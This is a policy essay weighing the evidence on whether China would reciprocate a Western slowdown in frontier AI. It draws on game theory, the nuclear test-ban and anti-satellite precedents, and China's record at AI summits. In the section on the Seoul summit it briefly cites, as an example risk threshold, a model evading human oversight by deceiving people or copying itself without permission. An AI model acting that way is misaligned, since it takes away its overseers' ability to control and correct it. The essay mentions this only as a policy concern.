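# Would China reciprocate Western restraint in frontier AI? The evidence

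## What reciprocity would mean and what counts as evidence

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A few companies build it, most of them American or Chinese. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some company heads have asked these developers to slow down or stop. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gathered more than 30,000 signatures in 2023 for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also argued for a slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported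 a hostile response from China.

The usual objection to such proposals is that China will not slow down if the United States and its allies do. In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rules out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". No Western government has ever paused frontier AI, so all the evidence on how China would respond is indirect.

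The objection combines three claims: that China wants to lead in frontier AI, that it could take the lead if America stood still, and that it would ignore an offer to slow down together. One of these can be true while another is false. If China were content to copy what others invent and make it cheaper, it would narrow the gap during an American pause without trying to advance the frontier itself. If it were short of chips, it might want the lead but be unable to take it for years. Even if it were eager and able to lead, it might still prefer a deal. People on both sides of the argument tend to use evidence for one claim as though it settled another. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered the 2025 call for a prohibition by pointing to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. His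 announcement is decent evidence that a large Chinese company wants to lead, but almost no evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer.

### Kinds of restraint

Restraint means deliberately developing or releasing AI more slowly or more narrowly than one could. A government can restrain itself unilaterally, on the condition that the other side does the same, or under a mutual agreement. China might well keep racing during a unilateral American pause to gain an advantage, yet still sign a mutual agreement, because under the agreement racing would end the American pause. Johnson's own remarks are consistent with this. He opposed a moratorium and a transnational regulator, but he thought that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another".

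Reciprocity is a specific kind of restraint, in which one side holds back because the other has. A Chinese regulator that delays a chatbot for fear of its political output would do so whatever happened in Washington. A Chinese company that trains a smaller model because it cannot buy enough chips will train a bigger one when the chips arrive. The test in each case is whether China would have done the same if the West had done nothing. Restraint that China adopts for its own reasons is still some evidence, since it shows that the state can hold its companies back and is willing to give something up to do so. Restraint forced by a chip shortage is mainly evidence about whether China could lead.

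### Two games

Whether an offer could work depends on how Beijing ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists usually describe the choice with one of two games. In both, each country either races or restrains, and the numbers show how one country ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the other restrains | 4 | 3 |
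| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains while the other races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, China does better by racing whatever America does. If America restrains itself, China's payoff is 4 from racing and 3 from restraint. If America races, China's payoff is 2 from racing and 1 from restraint. America faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

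In the assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each side's best reply is to match the other. If America restrains with probability p, China's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields exactly 1 more than restraint at every value of p, so no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

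The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs chosen. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to one in eight. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) base much of their case for an agreement on the fact that the worse racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back, and the less perfect verification has to be. They argue that the premises behind racing themselves imply an assurance game. If superintelligence would be powerful enough to overwhelm a nuclear-armed state, then losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it, and rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.

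*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an inequality for deciding whether China is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first, B the value of reaching it second, x the chance that a careful country still beats a rushing one, and c the damage that rushed development does to everyone. Before counting the shared damage, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by rushing against a careful rival. If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma; if c is larger, they are in an assurance game. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.2, so mutual restraint is stable when c is above 1.2. A country that expects to do nearly as well by arriving second has a small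 A − B and little reason to rush.

The inequality depends on what Chinese leaders believe about c, whatever its true size. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must seem to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The chance must reach 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if it is only as bad as victory is good. By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, which means that a lone pause always loses. But this formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both countries, so it describes a government that has dismissed that danger as remote. Some governments have done so, and China's may be one of them.

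In the game called Deadlock, a country prefers both sides racing to both sides pausing, so it would turn down even a perfectly verified truce. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form, since two players who both develop unsafely get 2 points each and two who both develop safely get 1. Over the whole race, however, accumulating risk can reverse this ranking. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation. If China thought the risk was trivial, it would still prefer mutual racing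 to a mutual pause.

China's position in the race matters as well. Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a laggard, and find a region they call Subversion, where the leader is frightened enough to pause and the laggard takes advantage. Suppose that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, that the winner takes everything, and that there is little doubt about the technology. At exact parity, either country prefers to join the other's pause once it considers catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. As the gap widens, the laggard's threshold rises towards 4.2 and the leader's falls to zero. If China is the laggard, it has to fear the technology considerably more than America does before it will join an American pause.

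Close competition can increase both the wish for an agreement and the temptation to break it. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider whether both countries would want a truce. They compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile lead should run, but two runners at the starting line should call off the race. They concede that where small leads compound into large ones, whoever is ahead has reason to push harder. Their argument is compatible with the analysis by Roussel and colleagues, in which the temptation to sprint peaks at parity, because that analysis concerns whether each country would keep a truce that nobody enforced.

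Reciprocity is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the countries play it repeatedly and each can see what the other did. Suppose each country restrains itself until the other races, and then races in every later round. With the payoffs in the table, continued restraint beats cheating as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. Abraham and colleagues warn that AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and that a country cannot punish cheating it fails to detect.

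### How far evidence should move a belief

Suppose an observer starts with a 30% belief that China would reciprocate. All the figures in this example are invented. China then issues a declaration in favour of AI safety. A China that would reciprocate issues one with probability 0.9, but declarations are cheap, so a China that would never reciprocate issues one with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule the new belief is

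(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76,

or a little over 35%. The declaration has barely moved the observer.

Now suppose China instead makes a sacrifice, which it would do with probability 0.5 if it were willing to reciprocate and 0.1 if it were not. The probability that China is willing becomes 0.15 / 0.22, or about 68%. Even a willing China is less likely to make this sacrifice than to do the act in the previous example, but the sacrifice is strong evidence because an unwilling China would rarely make it.

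The absence of an expected action is also evidence. If China had declined to make the easy declaration, the belief would have dropped from 30% to 12.5%, a larger change than making the declaration could produce. Repeated declarations add little. Five similar ones from the same government are far from five independent observations, because whatever led to the first probably led to the rest.

### Making restraint credible

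The hard part in practice is judging which acts an unwilling state would avoid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for the United States. In the paper, restraint means that a country that may one day have overwhelmingly powerful AI convinces its rivals in advance that it would not use it to threaten their survival, so that they have less reason to start a preventive war. This is different from a slowdown, but the paper's classification of signals also applies to a slowdown and to China as the sender. It sorts costly signals by when the state bears the burden. The examples in the table apply this classification to a slowdown.

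| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A leader's public pledge to keep training runs below a stated size |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | A one-off payment into a joint safety fund |
| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | The upkeep of a permanent inspectorate |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips in a third country that can seize them |

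Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals in their analysis. A state that means to exploit its rival gains more from lulling it than an honest state does, so it will accept the same costs and wait. A costly act is therefore weak evidence unless the cost is higher for a state that means to cheat. In the invented example above, suppose an unwilling China would perform the costly act with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. The observer's belief then rises only to 35%, about where the declaration left it.

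Tying hands and reducible costs can meet that standard, because a state that cheats loses something an honest state keeps. But the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating, and with AI that gain might be enormous. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, since a sum that looks huge today may look trivial to a state on the verge of superintelligence. They also describe a type shift problem, which is that leaders and their aims change. Private diplomatic assurances are cheap talk on this account, though regular talks help each side notice when the other's intentions are changing and let negotiators arrange costlier commitments.

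The strongest option is a foreclosure guarantee, an act that makes breaking the promise impossible or nearly so. Its main weakness is that it is hard to verify. A rival has to confirm that the AI systems it knows about comply and that there are no others, which for a slowdown means no secret training runs. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verification, since satellites can see very large data centres, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and mechanisms built into chips could add further checks. But access that proves compliance may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman regard political will as a bigger obstacle than verification.

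### Who decides in China

A signal also has to come from someone with the authority to keep the promise. In China, top authority rests with the Communist Party leadership under Xi, which works partly through Party commissions that coordinate the ministries. Xi set up the body for internet policy in 2014 and reportedly handed its chair to Cai Qi, a close ally, in 2023, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. The body's office is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified as the clear leader in regulating AI, with online content as its core business. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that in the early years of China's national AI plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work and the internet regulator was marginal.

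Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes how Chinese institutions now divide the work on AI. The science ministry serves as the office of a Party commission on science and technology and concentrates on strategy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, leads on spreading AI through the economy and has a critical role in computing power. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind the regulations. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train the models. A company's promise to test its models would not bind the state, and the internet regulator can hold back a chatbot but does not control how many data centres the planners approve. A slowdown would need all of these bodies and companies, and only the Party leadership could commit them all at once.

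## Nuclear tests and anti-satellite weapons as precedents

China's leaders have twice faced a US decision to give up a type of weapons test. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and in April 2022 it pledged not to destroy satellites in tests of direct-ascent missiles, which reach their target without entering orbit. China continued nuclear testing for almost four years after the US halt, then stopped and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It rejected the satellite pledge, but there is no public record of it destroying a satellite since 2007.

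### From refusal to signature

On 5 October 1993, a year into the American testing moratorium, China set off a nuclear device at its Lop Nur test site. More than 20 nations had urged it not to, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993). Bill Clinton responded by ordering preparations for possible American tests in 1994. The United States never conducted those tests, and China kept testing.

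Beijing objected to the terms of a ban. After one test, a Chinese spokesman said that a test ban would mean little without a global agreement not to use nuclear weapons first (*Mainland ignores test critics*, South China Morning Post). China also wanted the treaty to allow "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and it insisted on testing until the treaty came into force, as The Independent reported in June 1996. Western restraint was inconsistent too. France resumed testing in the South Pacific in 1995, and Australia condemned both the French and Chinese tests in a General Assembly debate (United Nations, 1995).

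China gave up both demands within weeks in mid-1996. It dropped its demand for an exemption for peaceful explosions. After a test on 8 June, the Chinese government announced that it would test once more before September, "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons", and then stop. It carried out that last test on 29 July. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), issued the same day, declared a moratorium from 30 July. On 10 September the UN General Assembly approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, by 158 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that on 24 September China became the second country to sign, after the United States.

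The simplest explanation is that China had done the testing it needed. In its July statement, China said that it now had "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had carried out 45 tests, a small share of the more than 2,000 worldwide reported in China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026). But China wanted a force large enough to deter an attack and did not need to match America's. On this reading, China would have stopped at about the same time without the American moratorium.

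The end of China's test series explains the date of its last test better than it explains why China signed the treaty. A government that had only finished testing for the moment could have stopped quietly and kept its right to resume. China's earlier position, that it would stop only once the treaty came into force, would have preserved that right to this day. The treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have not ratified it. By agreeing to stop at signature, China gave up an option that turned out to be valuable.

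The treaty also offered China permanence and international monitoring, which the American moratorium did not. Clinton's instructions in 1993 had made clear that a president could end the moratorium by order, whereas the treaty was meant to bind every nuclear power permanently. The treaty organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and China hosts some of the seismic stations and a laboratory that looks for radioactive traces. China was still wary of intrusive checks, and the final text requires at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve an on-site inspection.

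Testing had meanwhile become more damaging diplomatically. At a conference in 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, agreed to make it permanent. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) note in *Nuclear Testing* that the package included a commitment to conclude a test ban by 1996. China tested three times in the thirteen months after the conference. After France finished its tests in January 1996, China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing. In its July statement, China described its decision as partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. The timing is consistent with that explanation, although governments like to give flattering reasons for their decisions.

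Because all of this happened within about a year, nobody can say which change was decisive. By then, the American moratorium had already lasted more than three years with no visible effect on Chinese testing.

### Has China kept the moratorium?

The 1996 decision is much weaker evidence if China has been testing in secret since. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

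DiNanno alleged that China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report that found that decoupling in rock like that at Lop Nur reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-tonne explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The treaty's monitoring system can reliably identify only nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more, although comparison with records of earlier explosions at a known site may allow detection at a few tonnes.

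The American case rests mainly on a magnitude 2.75 signal at a seismic station in Kazakhstan, which another US official said was typical of a single explosion. On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later it added that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, whose cause it could not determine. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. No other government had confirmed the allegation by mid-February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM.

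China has overstated its defence. Li Song, its ambassador in Vienna, argued that the first CTBTO statement fully demonstrated that the accusation was groundless (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). But the CTBTO's network cannot reliably identify tests below 500 tonnes, so it could have missed a smaller one. On-site inspections might have settled the question, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force.

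The United States is also in an awkward position to accuse China. Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that the country would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with others. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report that the United States then cast the only vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee against that year's resolution on the test-ban treaty. China now urges the United States to recommit to the testing moratorium, much as the White House urged China to join one in 1993.

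The two governments have since taken the dispute into private talks. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that they were quietly discussing China's "rapidly expanding nuclear arsenal" and its compliance with the test ban. Lenta.ru's *В США рассказали о давлении на Китай по важному вопросу* (2026) adds that American officials raised the suspected tests at meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and that China rejected the claims. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites an October CNN report that officials had discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities, and that China had raised the idea first. *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, says that the discussions also covered test sites, though they remain informal. Suggesting a visit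 commits China to almost nothing, so letting American specialists into Lop Nur would be much better evidence. A government that had tested there in secret would be reluctant to let them in.

The American allegation concerns small, concealed explosions. Monitors would very probably have detected an undisguised test of more than about 500 tonnes, as they did all six North Korean tests. The moratorium therefore seems to have held for large tests, but it is uncertain whether it has held for tests too small for monitors to detect. It also left China free to build more warheads, which it has done.

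### The anti-satellite pledge

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own ageing weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States had not destroyed a satellite since 1985, although it had not promised to refrain, and this informal restraint did not stop China from testing. The United States shot down a failing satellite of its own the following year. India destroyed one in 2019 and Russia in 2021.

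The American pledge of April 2022 covered only destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles. The United States then asked other countries to make the same commitment. The UN General Assembly passed its resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), on 7 December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* lists China, Russia and Iran among the nine opponents. The resolution is not legally binding (Foye and Rosa Hernández, 2022, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*), so China rejected even a non-binding commitment.

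By October 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). That count overstates the campaign's success, because only one of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, the United States, had signed up. Of the other three, China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained.

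Chinese diplomats objected that the resolution banned one kind of test and left countries free to develop, deploy and use weapons against satellites. They also argued that a country that had already done its testing gave up little by making the pledge. This argument has some merit, since the United States kept the type of missile it had used in 2008. The first objection was also consistent with China's earlier position. In its July 1996 statement on nuclear testing, China had called on all countries not to develop or deploy space weapons or destabilising missile defences.

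China's preferred alternative is a treaty, first proposed with Russia in 2008, that would ban placing weapons in orbit. The United States has rejected it, partly because the treaty has no verification system and would let countries keep developing and stockpiling ground-based missiles like the one China fired in 2007. A government might make this proposal because it sincerely wants a broader agreement or because it wants to constrain only its rival. The December 2022 vote is therefore good evidence that China will not simply adopt a limit that Washington has chosen for itself, but we can infer little from it about whether China would accept a negotiated limit.

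China has nevertheless behaved much as the pledge requires. By American accounts it has kept testing related missiles, but it has not destroyed a satellite since 2007. This restraint began about fifteen years before the American pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused it. More likely causes are foreign criticism of the 2007 test and the danger that debris poses to China's space station and its growing number of satellites. But China has made no promise, so it can resume destructive tests whenever it likes, and other governments have little to hold it to.

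### How well the cases carry over to AI

A slowdown in AI would be harder to monitor than either kind of test. Other countries can detect the ground shaking from a large nuclear explosion, and radar can track the wreckage of a satellite. Satellites can spot a big data centre but cannot show whether it is training a new model or serving customers, and methods for checking an AI agreement are still immature. If a possible violation were too small for monitors to identify, the result could resemble the argument over June 2020, in which each government believes what suits it and outsiders cannot settle the matter. A 500-tonne explosion is as easy to detect now as it was in 1996, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a limit set now on the size of training runs could miss a dangerous model next year.

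China was behind the United States in both nuclear and anti-satellite weapons. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests by 1992, so a freeze that year would have preserved its advantage, and China kept testing until it had the force it wanted. China might respond the same way to an American pause in AI, with Chinese companies training larger models until their government decided that it had enough. But a country can have enough nuclear weapons without matching its rival, because a modest arsenal can deter a much larger one. AI may have no equivalent level that is enough, particularly if Chinese leaders come to want the most powerful systems for their own sake.

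AI is also a commercial product, which nuclear tests were not. Ending the tests disappointed weapons scientists and some generals, but a halt to frontier training would hurt large companies and an economic programme that the state supports. An agreement could soften this by limiting only new frontier models and leaving existing ones in use. The other difference is that the harm from AI is harder to see. Any satellite operator can see why debris is bad for them, which may be why China stopped making it without an agreement. This shared damage is the term c in the inequality that Abraham and colleagues propose. The corresponding danger from AI is disputed in both countries.

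Allowing for those differences, the two cases are evidence against the idea that China would reciprocate a unilateral American pause. China ignored the nuclear moratorium for years and voted against the satellite pledge within eight months. But the test-ban treaty is evidence that China can accept a mutual limit with outside monitoring and, for three decades, comply with at least the part that outsiders can observe. This casts doubt on the claim that China would never join an agreement.

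Two cases are too few to carry much weight, however. Different leaders made the two decisions, a quarter of a century apart, and only the treaty was a success. Its timing also fits the theory that China signed because it had finished testing. A slowdown in frontier AI would require China to stop a programme halfway through, which it did not do in either case.

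## What China signed at Bletchley, Seoul and later summits

Since 2023 governments have also negotiated about AI itself, mostly at summits that end with a declaration. China backed six of the ten government texts compared below. The United States backed seven and let an eighth pass without a vote. None of the ten is legally binding or requires a country to develop AI more slowly.

### Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China and the United States were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. One cause they named was "unintended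 issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does something its developers did not want. China's government has therefore accepted in writing that loss of control is a possible danger.

The signatories promised much less than this warning might suggest. They resolved to study the risks together, support a network of safety researchers and develop policies at home. They encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They also agreed that national approaches could differ, and that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation" regulation. A government could have doubled its spending on frontier AI the next day without breaking any of these commitments. China had little reason not to sign even if it never intended to restrain its AI development, so its signature is weak evidence that it is willing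 to slow down.

On the second day a smaller group discussed how to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and a group of American and European AI companies as participants, but not China.

### Seoul

China's government signed none of the three texts that governments issued at the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, although it is often said to have signed. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed a separate set of company commitments.

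The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three government texts and lists their participants. On 21 May, ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an attached statement of intent on safety science. The same ten countries had discussed testing at Bletchley. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The United States joined all three texts.

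Chinese officials attended the Seoul summit in person and took part in the second day's discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China did not sign the ministers' statement, but it is unclear whether it declined or the hosts never asked it to. Brazil and Ireland, which had both backed the Bletchley Declaration, are not among the signatories either.

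The ministers went into more detail than the governments at Bletchley. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Their examples were a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluation of dangerous models. But these were plans and acknowledgements, with no penalty for a country that ignored them.

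The company text went further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories, nine of them American. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in Paris, and the framework had to work roughly as follows:

1. The company decides in advance which severe risks it would consider intolerable, and sets thresholds for them.
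2. It assesses each frontier model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, to see how close the model is to a threshold.
3. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards and continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.
4. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company must stop. In the words of the text, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

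The closest any summit text comes to a promise to hold back frontier AI is a commitment by companies to abandon a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough. For example, a company might set its threshold at the ability to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If tests during training suggested that a model could do this, and no filter or security measure reduced the risk enough, the company would have to abandon the model.

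The promise has large gaps, however. It is voluntary, each company chooses its own thresholds, and no outside body decides whether a model has crossed them. Companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why. A company would have to stop because its own model was dangerous, whatever its rivals were doing, so keeping the promise would not be reciprocity.

The UK government accurately announced at the time that companies "including from China and the UAE" had made this commitment, but the wording is easy to misread as a commitment by China. Zhipu would probably not have joined a scheme run by two foreign governments if Beijing had objected, so its signature suggests that the Chinese government tolerated the commitments, not that it adopted them. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). DeepSeek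 and Alibaba did not sign. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed all three Chinese signatories in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* among those yet to publish a framework, along with France's Mistral and others.

### Paris and New Delhi

China resumed signing at the Paris summit in February 2025, and this time the United States refused. RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that China and around 60 other countries signed a final statement in favour of inclusive, open, ethical and safe AI. Britain, which had started the summits, did not sign either. China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing offered to cooperate with other governments on AI security and share the technology's progress with them. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by Paris, but the Paris signatories agreed only on general principles.

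China and the United States again endorsed the same text, the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It had the support of 88 countries and international organisations when the hosts released it (Fortune, 2026), and a later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92, including Russia and Iran. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and it describes nearly every initiative it mentions as voluntary. Its passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in it. In a little over two years, the summits had gone from a warning of catastrophe to a text that almost any government could endorse.

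### Military AI

A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), covers the use of AI by armed forces. Their texts are not about frontier development, but they call for limits on governments' own conduct, so they are a slightly harder test of what China will sign.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both backed a "call to action" that the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* described as modest. China recommended working through the United Nations.

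The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, but China did not (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). The blueprint called on states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* identifies this wording as China's main objection.

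Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China cannot have opposed the whole idea. The Blueprint's phrase "all actions" was broader and might have covered early warning and command systems. China may also have preferred to settle a nuclear question directly with Washington.

The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, notes that the new document left out human control of nuclear weapons. China still did not endorse it, so the nuclear wording was probably not its only objection. The United States did not endorse it either. According to Dawn, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at first, but Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 in its *A Coruña Declaration*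 (2026). Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told reporters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved ahead.

### The paired UN resolutions

In 2024 China and the United States each led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and each accepted the other's. The American one promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the Assembly adopted it in March without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). China was one of its 123 co-sponsors (DW, 2024, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*). The Biden administration said it had negotiated the text for more than three months and taken in comments from many countries, including China.

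China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 1 July and also passed the UN General Assembly without a vote. It encourages richer countries to help poorer ones develop AI. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that it calls for a fair business environment, which suits a country facing American limits on chip sales, and that it does not cover military uses. Neither country gave anything up in this exchange, though it looks like reciprocity.

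### The record side by side

The table covers government texts only, so it leaves out the company commitments that Zhipu signed.

| Text | China | United States | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led | No |
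| Seoul Declaration and statement of intent, May 2024 | Not a signatory | Signed | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Not a signatory | Signed | No |
| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Led | Let it pass without a vote | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | No |
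| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |

The American column changes with the president. Under Biden, the United States backed every text on the list except China's UN resolution, which it let pass without a vote. Under Donald Trump, it has endorsed only the New Delhi declaration. In October 2025 it also voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported. Just Security reports that it objected to "centralized control over a critical technology". Such changes between administrations are the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Neither the United States nor China supported a 2025 UN resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

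A missing signature doesn't prove that a country would never cooperate on AI, since the United States has also declined to sign. The table also gives no evidence that either country was matching the other. China signed in Paris even though the United States would not, and it stayed out of the Blueprint, which the United States had joined. However, there was little to reciprocate because these agreements involved no real obligations.

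### Why China signs some texts and not others

One explanation is that China signs broad statements because they don't constrain it, and avoids specific ones because somebody might later hold it to them. This fits most of the table. The Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi statements required almost nothing, while the Seoul ministers wanted to define dangerous capabilities and promote outside evaluation, and the Blueprint touched on nuclear command. The explanation is imperfect, though, because the Seoul statement would have constrained China very little in practice. The United States and 26 other countries signed it without changing what they did.

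The other explanation is that China avoids agreements it did not help design. The best example is the leaders' texts at Seoul, which came from a group of American allies and partners that had formed at Bletchley without China. The Seoul Declaration endorsed a code of conduct from the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China, and committed its signatories to promoting "democratic values". China's absence from such a text is hardly any evidence of its views on AI safety. China has also consistently preferred the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly, and it has since promoted a global AI organisation of its own.

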